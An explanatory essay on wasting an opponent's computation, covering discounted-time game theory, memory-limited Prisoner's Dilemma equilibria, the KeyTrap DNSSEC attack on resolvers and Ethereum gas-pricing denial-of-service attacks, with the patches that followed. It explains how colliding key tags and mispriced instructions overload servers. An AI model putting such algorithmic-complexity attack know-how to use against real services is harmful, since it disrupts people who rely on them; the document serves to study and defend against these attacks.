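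Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on December 5 that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without saying which. A few days earlier, *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) reported no public evidence that anyone had broken RSA-2048, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring 2,048-bit numbers. Fortnow and Santhanam's argument would still hold if someone found a fast way to factor, because Alice could use any other function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse.

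### Faster computers and patience

The discount depends on the number of computation steps, but people care about how much time passes. Fortnow and Santhanam describe two equally impatient players, each of whom loses half the payoff after one second. One player's computer performs a million operations per second and the other's performs a trillion, so their discount rates per step are about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². The player with the faster computer can take a million times as many steps for the same loss, just as a more patient player could.

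If both players have the same rate, Alice wins under the weak assumption that factoring takes more than quasi-linear time (time only slightly more than proportional to the number's length, n). The greater Bob's advantage in speed or patience, the harder factoring has to be. If his rate is the square of hers, factoring has to take more than about n² steps for Alice to win. If his advantage grew exponentially with 1/a, he could win by trying every divisor.

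Extra speed helps Bob much less when the work grows steeply with the length of the question. By the standard estimate for the best published method, a computer a million times faster than the one that factored the 896-bit number could factor a number of roughly 1,500 bits in the same time. Alice can cancel that advantage by adding a few hundred bits to her question. If the work were proportional to the length of the question, she would have to make it a million times as long.

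Fortnow and Santhanam suggest treating the attacker in a cryptographic protocol, who has to solve the hard problem, as the more patient player. In an exhaustion attack, the defender has to solve the hard problem instead, so the attacker may succeed with a much slower computer.

### Gradual loss and hard deadlines

A simpler way to make Alice win would be to give her ten seconds to choose a number and Bob 100 seconds to factor it. Fortnow and Santhanam object that Bob then loses if he needs 101 seconds, although the extra second should hardly matter. If Bob's payoff instead halves every 100 seconds, he keeps 50% of it by factoring the number in 100 seconds and 49.7% by taking 101. Fortnow had the same complaint about computer scientists who are happy with an answer in one hour and miserable if it takes 61 minutes, in his blog post *Discounted Time* (2008).

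Models with fixed time limits also don't account for improvements in computers. Bob might miss a 100-second limit today and meet it next year with the same program. With discounting, a faster computer changes his discount rate, and the model gives the consequences.

An attacker such as Hawkbot can exploit a hard deadline, because a small further delay turns the victim's valid answer into a failure. Under gradual discounting, the same delay reduces the victim's payoff only slightly. A hard limit can also make slow players look hostile. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a limit of 1,024 tokens left 78% of one language model's answers in a game empty, and the scoring software recorded them as defections.

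The drawback of gradual discounting is that it never forces a program to stop. Each step removes the same fraction of the remaining payoff, so the steps already taken should not affect a program's decision to continue. For example, a checker might be able to defect now for 1 point, or cooperate for 3 if it finishes its check, which it expects to take another 10¹¹ steps. Continuing is worth about 2.7 points after discounting, so it continues.

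If the check is still running after a trillion steps, and the checker again expects it to take another 10¹¹ steps, defecting is worth 0.37 and continuing is worth 1.00, so the checker should continue again. An opponent whose code always seems close to finishing could keep the checker running until almost none of the checker's payoff was left.

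## Repeated games in which filling the opponent's memory supports cooperation

Using up a player's computation can also protect cooperation, whereas in the cases so far it either threatened cooperation or made no difference. When two players know how many rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma they will play, each would like to defect in the last round, which requires keeping track of the round number. A player whose memory is full of other things can't keep track, so it goes on cooperating.

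### Why a known last round undermines cooperation

Suppose two players play 100 rounds with the payoffs from the opening section, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives 0. If they cooperated throughout, each would get 200 points. But a defector can't be punished after round 100, so both defect in that round, as they would in a single game. Both can foresee this in round 99, and since nothing they do then will change what happens in round 100, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so each player ends up with 0.

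This argument, called backward induction, requires a last round that both players can identify. Wu and Luo (2020) point out in *Summary for Presentation* that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the game never ends, or if its length is unknown or random. Real people often cooperate even when they know the length. Halpern and Pass find it hard to call these people irrational, since they earn much more than players who always defect.

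Perfectly rational players would also have to choose from an enormous number of strategies, 2^(2ⁿ − 1) for a game of n rounds (Halpern, 2008, *Computer Science and Game Theory*). For 100 rounds, writing out that number would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books, according to Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. Theorists therefore began to ask what happens if players can use only simple strategies.

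### Players with a limited number of states

The usual model of a simple player is a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move. The current state and the opponent's move determine the state for the next round. The machine's size is its number of states, and its only memory is its current state.

Tit for tat needs two states:

| State | Move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
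|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |

Cooperating until the last round and then defecting takes more states. In a four-round game, a machine can do it with four states, one for each round. Three are not enough against an opponent that keeps cooperating. The machine needs one state for defecting, which leaves two for the first three rounds, so it has to repeat one of them. It then cycles through the same states and never reaches the defecting state. By the same argument, a machine needs at least n states to defect for the first time in round n.

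If both players' machines have a size limit of at least two but fewer than n states, a pair of tit-for-tat machines is an equilibrium. A machine with n − 1 states can wait until the second-last round to defect, which earns it 1 extra point. Tit for tat then defects in the last round, so the machine gets at most 0 there instead of 2. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) uses this range of limits to explain how limited memory makes cooperation possible.

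A limit on size makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. Two machines that always defect are still an equilibrium, whatever their size.

### Filling the memory of larger machines

Abraham Neyman proved a stronger result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). It holds for any whole number k, provided the number of rounds, n, is large enough. If each player's maximum number of states is between n^(1/k) and n^k, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff per round is within 1/k of the payoff for mutual cooperation. If 10,000 rounds are enough for k = 2, each player's limit can be anywhere from 100 to 100 million states.

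A machine with 100 million states can easily count to 10,000, so a pair of tit-for-tat machines is no longer an equilibrium. The players need a pattern of play that uses up the extra states. The computer scientists Papadimitriou and Yannakakis described such a pattern in 1994, and the lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* set out its steps:

1. In the first d rounds, each player plays a random sequence of moves, called its business card.
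2. In the next d rounds, the players even out any difference in score that the cards caused.
3. They cooperate for a fixed number of rounds.
4. They both recite a combination of the two cards. For example, they cooperate wherever the cards match and defect wherever they differ.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the game ends.

If either player departs from the pattern, the other defects in every remaining round.

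Because the cards are random, a machine has to be ready for any card it might receive. It also has to keep the card in memory, because another recital is always coming. Both players recite the same sequence at the same time, so neither gains an advantage over the other during a recital.

Suppose the game has 1,000 rounds and each card has ten moves, so there are 1,024 possible cards. After 20 opening rounds, the players repeat a loop of 88 rounds of cooperation and a ten-round recital ten times. The most direct machine for this has a separate loop of 98 states for each card, about 100,000 states in all, plus about 11,000 for the opening. It would need a line of 980 states for each card, or about a million in all, to defect in the last round whatever card it received. If the limit is 112,000 states, the machine can follow the pattern but can't also count the rounds.

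The same limit can be expressed in bits. A machine with 112,000 states has about 17 bits of memory. Remembering the opponent's card takes ten bits and remembering the position in the loop takes seven. Remembering the round number instead of the position would take ten bits, bringing the total to 20, which is more than the machine has.

A player could free states by forgetting a few cards. Dropping one card frees 98 states, but counting to the end of the game after receiving some other card takes almost 900 more states, so the player would have to drop nine cards to be able to count after receiving one other card. Counting earns at most 1 extra point, while receiving a dropped card loses more than 1,600 points, because the player fails the first recital and the opponent defects for the rest of the game. A cleverer machine could save some states by letting similar cards share a loop, so these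 figures give the scale of the effect but don't establish an exact equilibrium.

The players defect in about half of the recital rounds, so in this example each player averages nearly 1.9 points per round instead of 2. Longer stretches of cooperation would raise the average, but each extra round adds a state to every loop.

### How much memory is too much

With enough states, no pattern can fill a machine's memory. A machine that has a different state for every possible history of its opponent's moves can carry out any strategy. There are 2^(t−1) such histories before round t, so the first n − 1 rounds require 2^(n−1) − 1 states. The last round requires only one state that cooperates and one that defects, and the machine can reuse earlier states for these, adding at most one. So 2^(n−1) states are always enough. Halpern reports that Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that defecting in every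 round becomes the only equilibrium again at this size.

They also showed that near-cooperation is possible up to sizes that grow exponentially with the length of the game, but more slowly. Under the payoffs used here, each player can average more than 2 − ε per round if the game is long enough and at least one player has fewer than 2^(cn) states. Halpern gives c as ε/(12(1 + ε)). Tillett, in *Bounded Rationality in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, has 6 instead of 12, which would allow twice as many bits of memory.

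With ε = 0.1, Halpern's constant gives a limit of about 7.6 bits of memory per 1,000 rounds. A computer with eight gigabytes of memory would be below that limit only in a game of more than eight trillion rounds. The theorem therefore has little relevance to ordinary software that plays a few thousand rounds, unless someone restricts its memory.

Limiting one player's memory is enough to support cooperation. A player with unlimited memory can defect at the very end, but this hardly changes the average payoff over thousands of rounds. The limited player would like to defect just before then, but it can't tell when the end is near.

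Researchers have found a similar pattern when they measure a strategy by the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* cites a 2005 result by Lacote that cooperation can survive in games of fixed length if and only if one player's shortest program is much shorter than the number of rounds. Such a program can still count the rounds, since the number 1,000 takes only ten bits to write, but it can't contain a long random sequence.

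The agreements that limited memory makes possible can be unfair. Neyman's later paper, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, covers two-player games in general. As the game gets longer, the possible equilibrium payoffs approach the same range as in Tennenholtz's theorem about programs that read each other's code. This holds if one player's size grows more slowly than exponentially and both players' sizes are at least the number of rounds.

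The pattern is also easy to break by accident. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that cooperation based on "exhausting" a machine will collapse if there is any noise. In the 1,000-round example, suppose each player misreads one move in 1,000. The chance that neither makes a mistake is about 14%, and any mistake looks like a deviation, which the other player punishes until the end of the game. An opponent who secretly has more memory does less damage. Wu and Luo, in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, call the theorem "fragile" because a larger machine can get a higher payoff, but in this example the larger machine gains at most 1 point out of nearly 1,900.

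### Charging a small price for memory

Halpern and Pass doubt that business cards explain why people cooperate, because the strategies are complicated and need large machines. In their own version, they use their framework from the previous section to lower players' payoffs slightly for using memory, and no player fills another's memory.

In their game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −5. Each machine receives its opponent's last move as an input, so tit for tat needs no memory and loses nothing. Any machine that uses memory loses at least α. The players discount the future by multiplying the payoff from round m by δ^m.

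If memory were free, the best reply to tit for tat would be to cooperate until the last round, N, and then defect. Defecting earns 2 extra points, worth 2δ^N after discounting. But keeping track of the round number lowers the player's payoff by α, so if α is at least 2δ^N, the player gains nothing overall.

For example, let δ be 0.9 and α be 0.01. In a game of 20 rounds, defecting at the end gains a player 0.24, which is more than the 0.01 deducted for the memory needed to count rounds. In a game of 51 rounds, it gains only 0.0093, so the player does better not to count. Two tit-for-tat players get about 26.9 each over those 51 rounds, so both the gain and the deduction are tiny in comparison.

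A player might instead defect without counting, perhaps at random, and hope that the defection falls in the last round. A machine without memory can't tell the last round from any other in which its opponent has just cooperated, so it is at least as likely to defect too early as to defect for the first time in the last round. Defecting one round early earns 2 points but loses at least 6 in the next round, when tit for tat retaliates. Halpern and Pass show that this strategy loses points on average if δ is above 0.5 and the game has more than two rounds. Both players using tit for tat is then an equilibrium whenever α is at least 2δ^N.

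The same argument works without discounting if the payoff a player loses by using memory grows without limit as the game gets longer. It also works in part if only one player loses payoff by using memory. That player uses tit for tat, and the other cooperates until the last round and then defects.

Halpern and Pass suggest testing the explanation by showing people a counter with the number of rounds left, like the lap counters used in competitive swimming. If people then behave differently, remembering the round number was probably a burden. In a repeated game between programs, any system that displays the round number would let them track it without using their own memory, which would remove the reason to keep cooperating in the last round.

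### What a player gives up when memory runs short

Limited memory supports cooperation in these games because punishing a defector takes less memory than planning a last-round defection. In a game of 1,000 rounds, tit for tat needs one bit to record whether the opponent has just defected, while tracking the round number takes ten. A memory limit between those two amounts prevents an agent from planning a last-round defection but still lets it check whether its opponent has just defected.

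A tighter limit would remove the check as well. A machine with one state can't respond to its opponent at all, so it has to cooperate in every round or defect in every round. Defecting is then better whatever the other player does, and cooperation fails, as it does for players with unlimited memory:

| States each player may have | Can it punish a defection? | Can it plan a last-round defection? | Best outcome in equilibrium |
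|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Defection in every round |
| 2 to n − 1 | Yes | No | Cooperation in every round |
| n or more, but few enough for business cards to fill | Yes | Only by forgetting cards | Cooperation in most rounds, if the game is long |
| 2^(n−1) or more | Yes | Yes | Defection in every round |

The business cards also let each player choose what to give up. A player loses at most 1 point by losing count of the rounds but more than 1,600 by failing a recital, so it gives up the count. The buyer in the opening example has no such choice when the seller's program contains an endless loop. The wasted computation is part of the check, so the buyer can stop it only by abandoning the check.

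## The KeyTrap attack on servers that verify internet addresses

An attacker can waste a checker's computation without an endless loop by sending a small input chosen to trigger the program's slowest behaviour. This is called an algorithmic complexity attack. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) introduced the idea. One of its targets was the hash table, which many programs use to find stored items quickly. A formula turns each item into a slot number, and the program looks only in that slot. Items normally spread out over the slots, so a search takes about one step. If an attacker sends 10,000 items that all belong in the same slot, the program must compare each new item with all the earlier ones, which takes about 50 million comparisons in total.

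Crosby and Wallach used less bandwidth than a typical dial-up modem to attack a server running Bro, a program that monitors a network for intruders. After six minutes, the server was using all its processing power and dropping up to 71% of its traffic. As a defence, they recommended randomly choosing the formula that assigns items to slots, so that an attacker can't predict which items will share a slot.

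Twenty years later, four researchers in Germany found a similar weakness in the servers that look up internet addresses. They named the attack KeyTrap.

### How a resolver decides whether to return an address

To open a website, a browser needs the numeric address for the site's name. It requests this address from a resolver, a server usually run by an internet provider or a company such as Google. The resolver gets the address from servers chosen by the domain's owner. In the original Domain Name System (DNS), resolvers could not distinguish genuine answers from forged ones.

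An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures to a domain's records. The domain's owner signs the records with a private key and publishes the matching public key, which the resolver uses to check the signatures. As Zhang, Bertino and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mind the Gap*, the resolver can trust that public key because the operator of the level above, such as .com, vouches for it. The chain continues up to the root of the system, whose key the resolver already has.

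The resolver returns the address if at least one signature is valid, and otherwise must withhold it and send an error called SERVFAIL. For a signed domain, the resolver is therefore a conditional cooperator that refuses by default. In December 2023, about 31% of the world's web clients used resolvers that check signatures, according to figures cited in *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail*, the KeyTrap paper by Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues (2024).

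### Why the number of checks multiplies

A legitimate domain often has several keys and signatures at once. An owner who replaces a key keeps the old one available for a while, because resolvers still hold copies of older records. *Until recently, all DNS software and services were apparently vulnerable to DoS*, an explainer from the .nl registry SIDN, notes that this overlap occurs at every key change. Owners may also offer a newer type of signature alongside an older one that more resolvers support.

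Each signature includes a key tag, a number from 0 to 65,535 that tells the resolver which key to try. The tag comes from a simple sum over the key's data, so two keys can have the same tag by chance. The DNSSEC standard requires the resolver to try every key with the right tag until one works. A later document, from 2013, recommends trying every signature as well. Both rules were meant to keep a website reachable even if one of its keys was out of date or one of its signatures was broken.

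A resolver needs at most s checks for a response with s signatures and k keys if every key has a different tag, because each signature then points to a single key. If all the keys share a tag, each signature could belong to any of them, so the resolver may need s × k checks. With 100 of each, as in an example from *LAPRAD* (2025), that is 10,000 checks instead of 100. Sending ten times as many keys and signatures would take about ten times as much data but require 100 times as many checks.

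An honest domain rarely causes that much work even if its tags collide, because the resolver stops at the first valid combination. An attacker can run a domain whose signatures match none of its keys, so the resolver has to try every combination. Invalid signatures take almost no computing to produce. Finding keys that share a tag takes more computing, but the attacker can do it once and reuse the keys in every attack.

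The 2003 defence doesn't work here. A program can choose a secret formula for its own hash table, but the domain's owner and the resolver have to compute the same tag from the same key, so their formula has to be public.

The rule about trying every key dates from 1999, and BIND, a widely used resolver program, had contained vulnerable code since 2000. Some engineers had worried about colliding tags, but nobody had turned them into a working attack. *LAPRAD* later reported that a language model rediscovered KeyTrap in seven prompts, starting from an example of a different DNS attack. But descriptions of KeyTrap had been public since February 2024, so the model may have learned about it in training.

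### What one response did to each resolver

Heftrig and colleagues tested the attack on a private network. They ran each resolver on one processor core while an ordinary client asked it for ten addresses per second. They counted a request as lost if it got no answer within five seconds. The attacking domain's response required nearly 200,000 signature checks.

All the resolvers stopped answering the ordinary client until they had finished these checks. Only Akamai's resolver could still return addresses it had already stored, because it handled those separately. The table shows how long a single response kept each resolver busy.

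| Resolver software | Time to finish the checks | What made the time unusual |
|---|---|---|
| BIND 9 | 16 hours 17 minutes | Searched the whole list of keys again before each check |
| Unbound | 16 minutes 54 seconds | Asked the domain five more times after the checks failed |
| Akamai CacheServe | 3 minutes 6 seconds | |
| Stubby | 3 minutes 4 seconds | |
| PowerDNS | 2 minutes 50 seconds | |
| Knot | 51 seconds | Had room for only 126 keys |

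Microsoft's Windows Server was also vulnerable, and the developers of the public services run by Cloudflare, Google, OpenDNS and Quad9 confirmed that those services were too. Two lookup tools in the test were immune because they never check signatures.

Unbound's retries served the same purpose as the standard's rules. If one of an honest domain's servers sends a bad answer, another may send a good one. Against KeyTrap, the retries made Unbound do all the work six times. With repeated queries turned off, Unbound finished in 176 seconds. In April 2026, an engineer suggested on a mailing list that resolvers should go back to a domain's servers whenever validation fails. Ondřej Surý, who works on BIND, rejected the idea because a malicious domain could use it to make a resolver do ever more work.

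The researchers also counted processor instructions. Unbound used about 811,500 to look up an ordinary signed domain and about 1.7 trillion to look up the attacking one, roughly two million times as many. This ratio compares the attack with an ordinary request, not with the attacker's own computing. But launching the attack takes little more than sending a request and serving a prepared response. If that takes the attacker about as much computing as an ordinary lookup takes the resolver, the resolver also does around two million times as much computing as the attacker.

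Running the resolver on several processor cores helped only until the attacker sent enough requests to occupy them all. An average of one attack request every seven seconds against Unbound with four threads blocked 99.999% of ordinary requests throughout a two-hour test. A limit on requests per client would not have stopped such a slow attack.

### What the attacker gets

Refusing by default didn't protect the resolver, because the attacker wanted to disrupt it rather than gain its trust. The malicious domain's owner loses nothing when the resolver refuses it, since nobody has a reason to visit the domain.

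The resolver isn't playing a Prisoner's Dilemma either, since it gains nothing by withholding a valid address. When one program stalls another in a tournament, it affects only the two players in that match, but a stalled resolver also fails everyone else who depends on it, including people who have never heard of the attacker's domain.

An operator can end a KeyTrap attack immediately by turning off signature checks. Heftrig and colleagues warn that resolvers would then accept forged addresses, and that an attacker might overload a resolver to get the operator to turn the checks off.

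An attacker can also deceive a resolver without exhausting its computation. Zhang and colleagues found that the owner of one signed domain could make some resolvers return forged addresses for certain neighbouring domains and mark those addresses as authentic. The resolvers finished their checks in the normal time but reached the wrong result because of a gap between two of the standard's rules. Four resolver makers have since released fixes. A limit on computation would not have prevented this attack, just as timers in the 2013 tournament did not help programs that misjudged Quinn's program.

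### Patches that limited the wrong thing

The researchers reported KeyTrap privately on 2 November 2023. A group of 31 software makers, service operators and standards experts then worked on fixes in secret for more than three months. The group preferred fast fixes to elaborate long-term ones (Heftrig, Schulmann and Waidner, 2024). The researchers attacked each proposed patch, and several early ones failed.

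Akamai's first patch allowed 32 failed signature checks per query. Each query then took little computation, but 150 malicious queries per second still overwhelmed the resolver. BIND's developers tried allowing no failures, but their patch didn't limit the hashes (short fingerprints of data) that a resolver also computes to match a domain's keys with the records that authenticate them. By sending ten requests per second, the researchers made the patched BIND lose more than 72% of ordinary requests.

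Akamai then refused responses with more than four keys sharing a tag and kept its limit on failed checks. The researchers got around this by using many valid signatures on separate records. Since no check failed, the limit never applied, and four requests per second were enough to block over 90% of ordinary traffic.

These patches treated failed checks as the sign of an attack, but successful checks take computing time too. The first patch to withstand every version of the attack also limited the total number of checks, successful or not, for the kind of query the researchers had exploited. With this patch, Akamai's resolver lost no ordinary requests, even when it received more than ten malicious requests per second.

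As in the Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, some limits failed because of mistakes in the code. Knot's developers had limited failed checks to 32, but a bug kept the limit from working properly, and the resolver dropped over 60% of ordinary requests. One version of BIND's patch crashed after about 70 seconds under attack. The developers fixed both bugs.

The Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), which makes BIND, released its patches on 13 February 2024. ISC's *BIND 9 Security Release and Multi-Vendor Vulnerability Handling* (2024) describes how BIND now limits the work it does to validate one answer and runs validation separately from its other tasks. An attack that gets past every limit should still take up no more than about half of the processor's capacity.

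Before BIND's patch, a single response could keep a processor core fully occupied for hours. Petr Špaček of ISC calculated that after the patch, an attacker would need to send about 125 queries per second to keep one core fully occupied. His computer could check about 2,000 signatures per second, and the patch limited BIND to 16 checks per message.

*Upper limit values for DNS* (Fujiwara and Thessalonikefs, 2026) lists the limits now in use. BIND's default limits are 16 checks and one failure for each lookup that it can't answer from stored records, and it gives up on any query after ten seconds. Unbound tries at most eight signatures for each set of records and makes at most 32 attempts per query. In tests of an early patched version of Unbound, one malicious request used as much computing as about eight ordinary ones, down from about two million.

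Limiting one kind of work still leaves servers open to attacks that exploit other kinds. Fujiwara and Thessalonikefs also mention ReTrap, a more recent family of attacks by Zuyao Xu and Xiang Li, which targets steps in DNSSEC validation that still had no limit.

In 1987, long before the attack, the DNS standard told developers that their top priority should be to "bound the amount of work" a request could cause, but it gave few numbers. ISC defends that choice, arguing that if the standard had allowed a name to redirect to another name only twice, for example, today's content delivery networks, which store copies of websites around the world, could not have developed. But Duan, Xu and Perrig (2026) say in *DNS Work Amplification* that the standards are still unclear about which actions count towards a limit, when the counters reset and what values are safe.

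### Honest domains that the limits refuse

When a resolver reaches its limit, it stops and typically returns SERVFAIL, the same error it gives for a forged address. The limit on colliding keys has little effect on legitimate domains. Among the million most popular domains, Heftrig and colleagues found only two with colliding keys, and neither had more than two keys with the same tag, so Akamai's limit of four would not have affected them.

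Limits on failed checks are riskier because honest domains also fail checks for reasons other than colliding key tags. Soon after the patches came out, Špaček reported that BIND's limits had broken access to paste.debian.org, a site for sharing text. Half of its signatures were broken, although none of its key tags collided. Its name also redirected through a chain of three other names.

Small faults are more likely to add up in a chain like this. Suppose each of three redirections and the final address has one good signature and one broken one, and the resolver picks at random which to try first. It would meet at least two broken signatures 11 times out of 16, and a limit of one failure would make it refuse the site. Under the old rules, it would have tried the other signature each time and returned the address.

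Resolvers also have different limits, so the same domain may work on one and fail on another, as Thessalonikefs (2025) pointed out on the standards group's mailing list. Domain owners can't query a resolver for its limit. Heftrig and colleagues (2024) warn in *Protocol Fixes for KeyTrap Vulnerabilities* that this uncertainty discourages owners from using DNSSEC. An owner can avoid the problem by not signing the domain, because resolvers return addresses for unsigned domains without checking signatures. Strict limits could therefore lead to less verification overall.

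They propose requiring every resolver to allow a minimum number of checks, and using messages to tell a domain's servers how many checks remain. They would also replace the key tag with an identifier that must be unique to each key in a domain.

*Collision Free Keytags for DNSSEC* (Andrews, Huque and Thessalonikefs, 2025) similarly proposed banning colliding tags. A single owner can easily avoid collisions, since software can discard a new key whose tag is already in use and generate another. This is harder when several companies sign the same domain and each creates its own keys. John Levine, another participant in the discussion, objected that attackers would ignore the ban, so resolvers would still need their defences. He also asked whether resolvers would have to reject every collision, including the few accidental ones. The draft expired in September 2025 without being adopted.

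A more lenient option is to refuse domains with colliding keys only when the resolver is unusually busy. Peter Thomassen of deSEC, which hosts signed domains, supported this in February 2024. He noted that nobody had seen a KeyTrap attack outside the laboratory, and thought the existing patches might be enough until someone did.

Refusing by default can cut off far more than one website, even with no attacker and no limit involved. Cloudflare's *A broken DNSSEC rollover took down .AL* (2026) describes how a failed key change took down .al, Albania's top-level domain. In response, Cloudflare turned off signature checks for .al on its public resolver and added a new code to the resolver's responses so that the software receiving them could tell the address was unverified.

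The rules require such exceptions to expire automatically and recommend a maximum of one week. The resolver's administrator has to set up each exception for a particular domain. Running out of computation doesn't trigger one, so a KeyTrap attack can't switch off the checks on its own.

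## Blockchain nodes that must check costly transactions

A blockchain is a record of transactions stored as a chain of blocks. It is useful only if all the computers that maintain it, called nodes, hold the same record without a central authority. Nodes therefore have to reach the same verdict on a transaction, unlike resolvers, which can disagree about a domain if their limits differ.

When a node receives a new block, it runs the block's transactions and compares the result with the one the block's creator announced. If nodes skipped this step, the creator could spend the same coins twice or invent new ones. A node that follows the rules is a conditional cooperator because it builds on another node's block only after checking it.

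### Unpaid checks in a race for the next block

Ethereum is a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments. Until 2022 it relied on miners, as Bitcoin still does. Miners race to solve a puzzle that takes a great deal of computing, and the first to solve it adds the next block and collects new coins and the fees from the block's transactions. Jain, Saxena and colleagues (2016) point out in *How to verify computation with a rational network* that the other miners earn nothing for checking the block. Checking also delays their start on the next puzzle.

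If a block contains a transaction that takes a long time to check, a miner who checks it falls behind in the race to mine the next block, but one who skips the check may build on an invalid block and lose the reward when others reject it. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) called this choice the verifier's dilemma.

*Research on the Security of Blockchain Data* (2018) describes two attacks that Luu and colleagues identified. In one, someone posts a task that takes a lot of computation in order to waste the miners' time. In the other, someone claims a reward for solving a hard problem but submits a wrong solution, expecting most miners to skip the check and accept it.

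*Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how much a miner can gain by skipping checks. Ten miners have equal computing power and together need 12 seconds of mining to find a block. Checking a block takes 3.18 seconds. Miners don't need to check their own blocks, so each miner who follows the rules spends an average of about 2.9 seconds per block on checking. If one miner skips all checks, its share of the blocks rises from 10% to 12.2%. By the same reasoning, a miner who checks while the other nine skip would get about 8%. The table gives one miner's share when every block is valid.

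| | The other nine check | The other nine skip |
|---|---|---|
| **The miner checks** | 10% | about 8% |
| **The miner skips** | about 12% | 10% |

Each miner does better by skipping the checks, whatever the others do. If all ten skip, each still gets 10%, but nobody would notice a false transaction, and the coins they earn would probably lose value. The miners face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which checking means cooperating.

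How invalid blocks change the comparison depends on what the other miners do. A miner who skips the check and builds on an invalid block loses the reward if the others check, while one who checks and rejects the block is left working on a chain that nobody else follows if the others skip. According to Jain and colleagues, a rational miner doesn't know whether to check a transaction that takes a lot of computation to check.

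### The Bitcoin fork of July 2015

On 4 July 2015, a stricter rule for signature formats took effect on Bitcoin. BTC Nuggets, a small miner that had not upgraded its software, produced an invalid block. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks*, the much larger F2Pool and AntPool then built five more blocks on top of it. The only transactions in these five blocks paid the miners' own rewards. A miner that hasn't read the previous block can't tell which payments it already includes, so the safe choice is to include none.

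The next day, a second invalid chain grew to three blocks. The miners lost more than $50,000 in income, and some wallets showed payments as confirmed when they were not. Many of the miners had announced that they would enforce the new rule.

Developers worked out the cause within hours. Todd (2015) explained in the mailing-list thread *Fork of invalid blocks due to BIP66 violations* that miners were using modified software that started on the next block before it had received and checked the last one. This saved a few seconds to tens of seconds per block, which mattered because profit margins were thin. Another developer in the thread estimated that almost half of Bitcoin's mining power was working this way.

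*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) cites the fork as a case of the verifier's dilemma. The fork shows that miners will accept blocks without checking them to save a few seconds. But nobody had made the blocks slow to check, and miners saved part of that time by not waiting for data to arrive.

### Gas, a budget that the sender pays for

Anyone can store a program on Ethereum, and every node runs it when a transaction calls it. To keep an endless loop from stopping the whole network, Ethereum charges for each instruction in units called gas. *Broken Metre* (Perez and Livshits, 2020) lists prices of 3 gas for an addition, 5 for a multiplication and 20,000 for storing a new value, on top of 21,000 for any transaction.

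The sender sets the maximum gas the transaction may use and a price per unit. If the gas runs out, the nodes stop the program and undo its effects, but the sender still pays. Each block also has a gas cap, which was 10 million in January 2020. Gas is therefore a budget, and nodes by default refuse a transaction that exceeds it. Because nodes count instructions instead of seconds, fast and slow nodes stop at the same point and reach the same result.

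The scheme works only if the price of each instruction reflects the work it causes. In September 2016, an attacker flooded Ethereum with transactions that repeatedly called EXTCODESIZE, an instruction that looks up the size of another program. Each call cost 20 gas, even though the node might have to read the program from disk. Buterin (2016), in *Transaction spam attack*, reported that checking a block could take about 50,000 disk reads and 20 to 60 seconds. Block production fell to between a third and a half of its usual rate, but the network didn't halt or split.

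Perez and Livshits estimate that less than one cent bought about 1,500 of these instructions. At that price, the 50,000 reads cost the attacker about a third of a dollar, and every node on the network had to perform them.

A second attack used a free instruction to create huge numbers of accounts, which filled the nodes' memory. Ethereum Classic (2016), a separate blockchain that suffered similar attacks, estimated that the attackers spent thousands of dollars over several weeks. The attacks harmed users mostly by causing delays.

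Miners could respond quickly by voting to cut the gas cap to about a third of its previous level. Developers also proposed software that would halve a miner's target for the cap whenever a block took more than five seconds to process. But Swende (2016), in *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes*, concluded that better software was not enough and that the prices had to change. The price of EXTCODESIZE rose from 20 gas to 700, so 50,000 lookups would then cost 35 million gas, roughly eight times the cap before the emergency cut.

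### Why the prices went wrong again

Perez and Livshits measured how long instructions took to run in transactions from 2018. Division cost the same amount of gas as multiplication but took about five times as long. They then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, to search for programs that ran as slowly as possible for their gas. The programs it produced were on average more than 100 times slower than typical ones. One block's worth took about 93 seconds to run, while the network produced a new block roughly every 13 seconds.

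Another problem is that the right gas charge for a lookup changes over time, because nodes store accounts in a tree and each lookup takes more disk reads as the tree grows. *Dodging a bullet* (Swende and Szilagyi, 2021) describes an attack that researchers reported privately in October 2019. A short loop of random lookups using 10 million gas kept nodes busy for 38 to 90 seconds.

The developers first considered an extra charge whenever a lookup found nothing. They dropped the idea because a node discovers this only after doing the lookup, so an attacker could leave too little gas to pay the charge, get the work for free and repeat the trick. The rule they adopted in April 2021 charges more the first time a transaction touches an item and less after that. It weakened the attack about fivefold, and a faster way of storing accounts weakened it another tenfold. Swende and Szilagyi estimated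 that filling a block cost about 1.5 ether.

Higher gas prices don't cover every kind of damage. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes the Nurgle attack, in which an attacker creates accounts that unbalance the tree storing them. The attacker follows the gas rules at every step, but later lookups become slower. The survey recommends treating gas prices as measurements and updating them regularly.

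An attacker can also avoid the fee, because Ethereum charges only for transactions that enter a block. Yaish, Qin and colleagues note in *Speculative Denial-of-Service Attacks In Ethereum* that a node may have to run a transaction to find out whether it can include it. They designed transactions that cause a lot of work and then turn out to be ineligible. On a test network, 140 of these were enough to stop a victim from including any transactions in its blocks.

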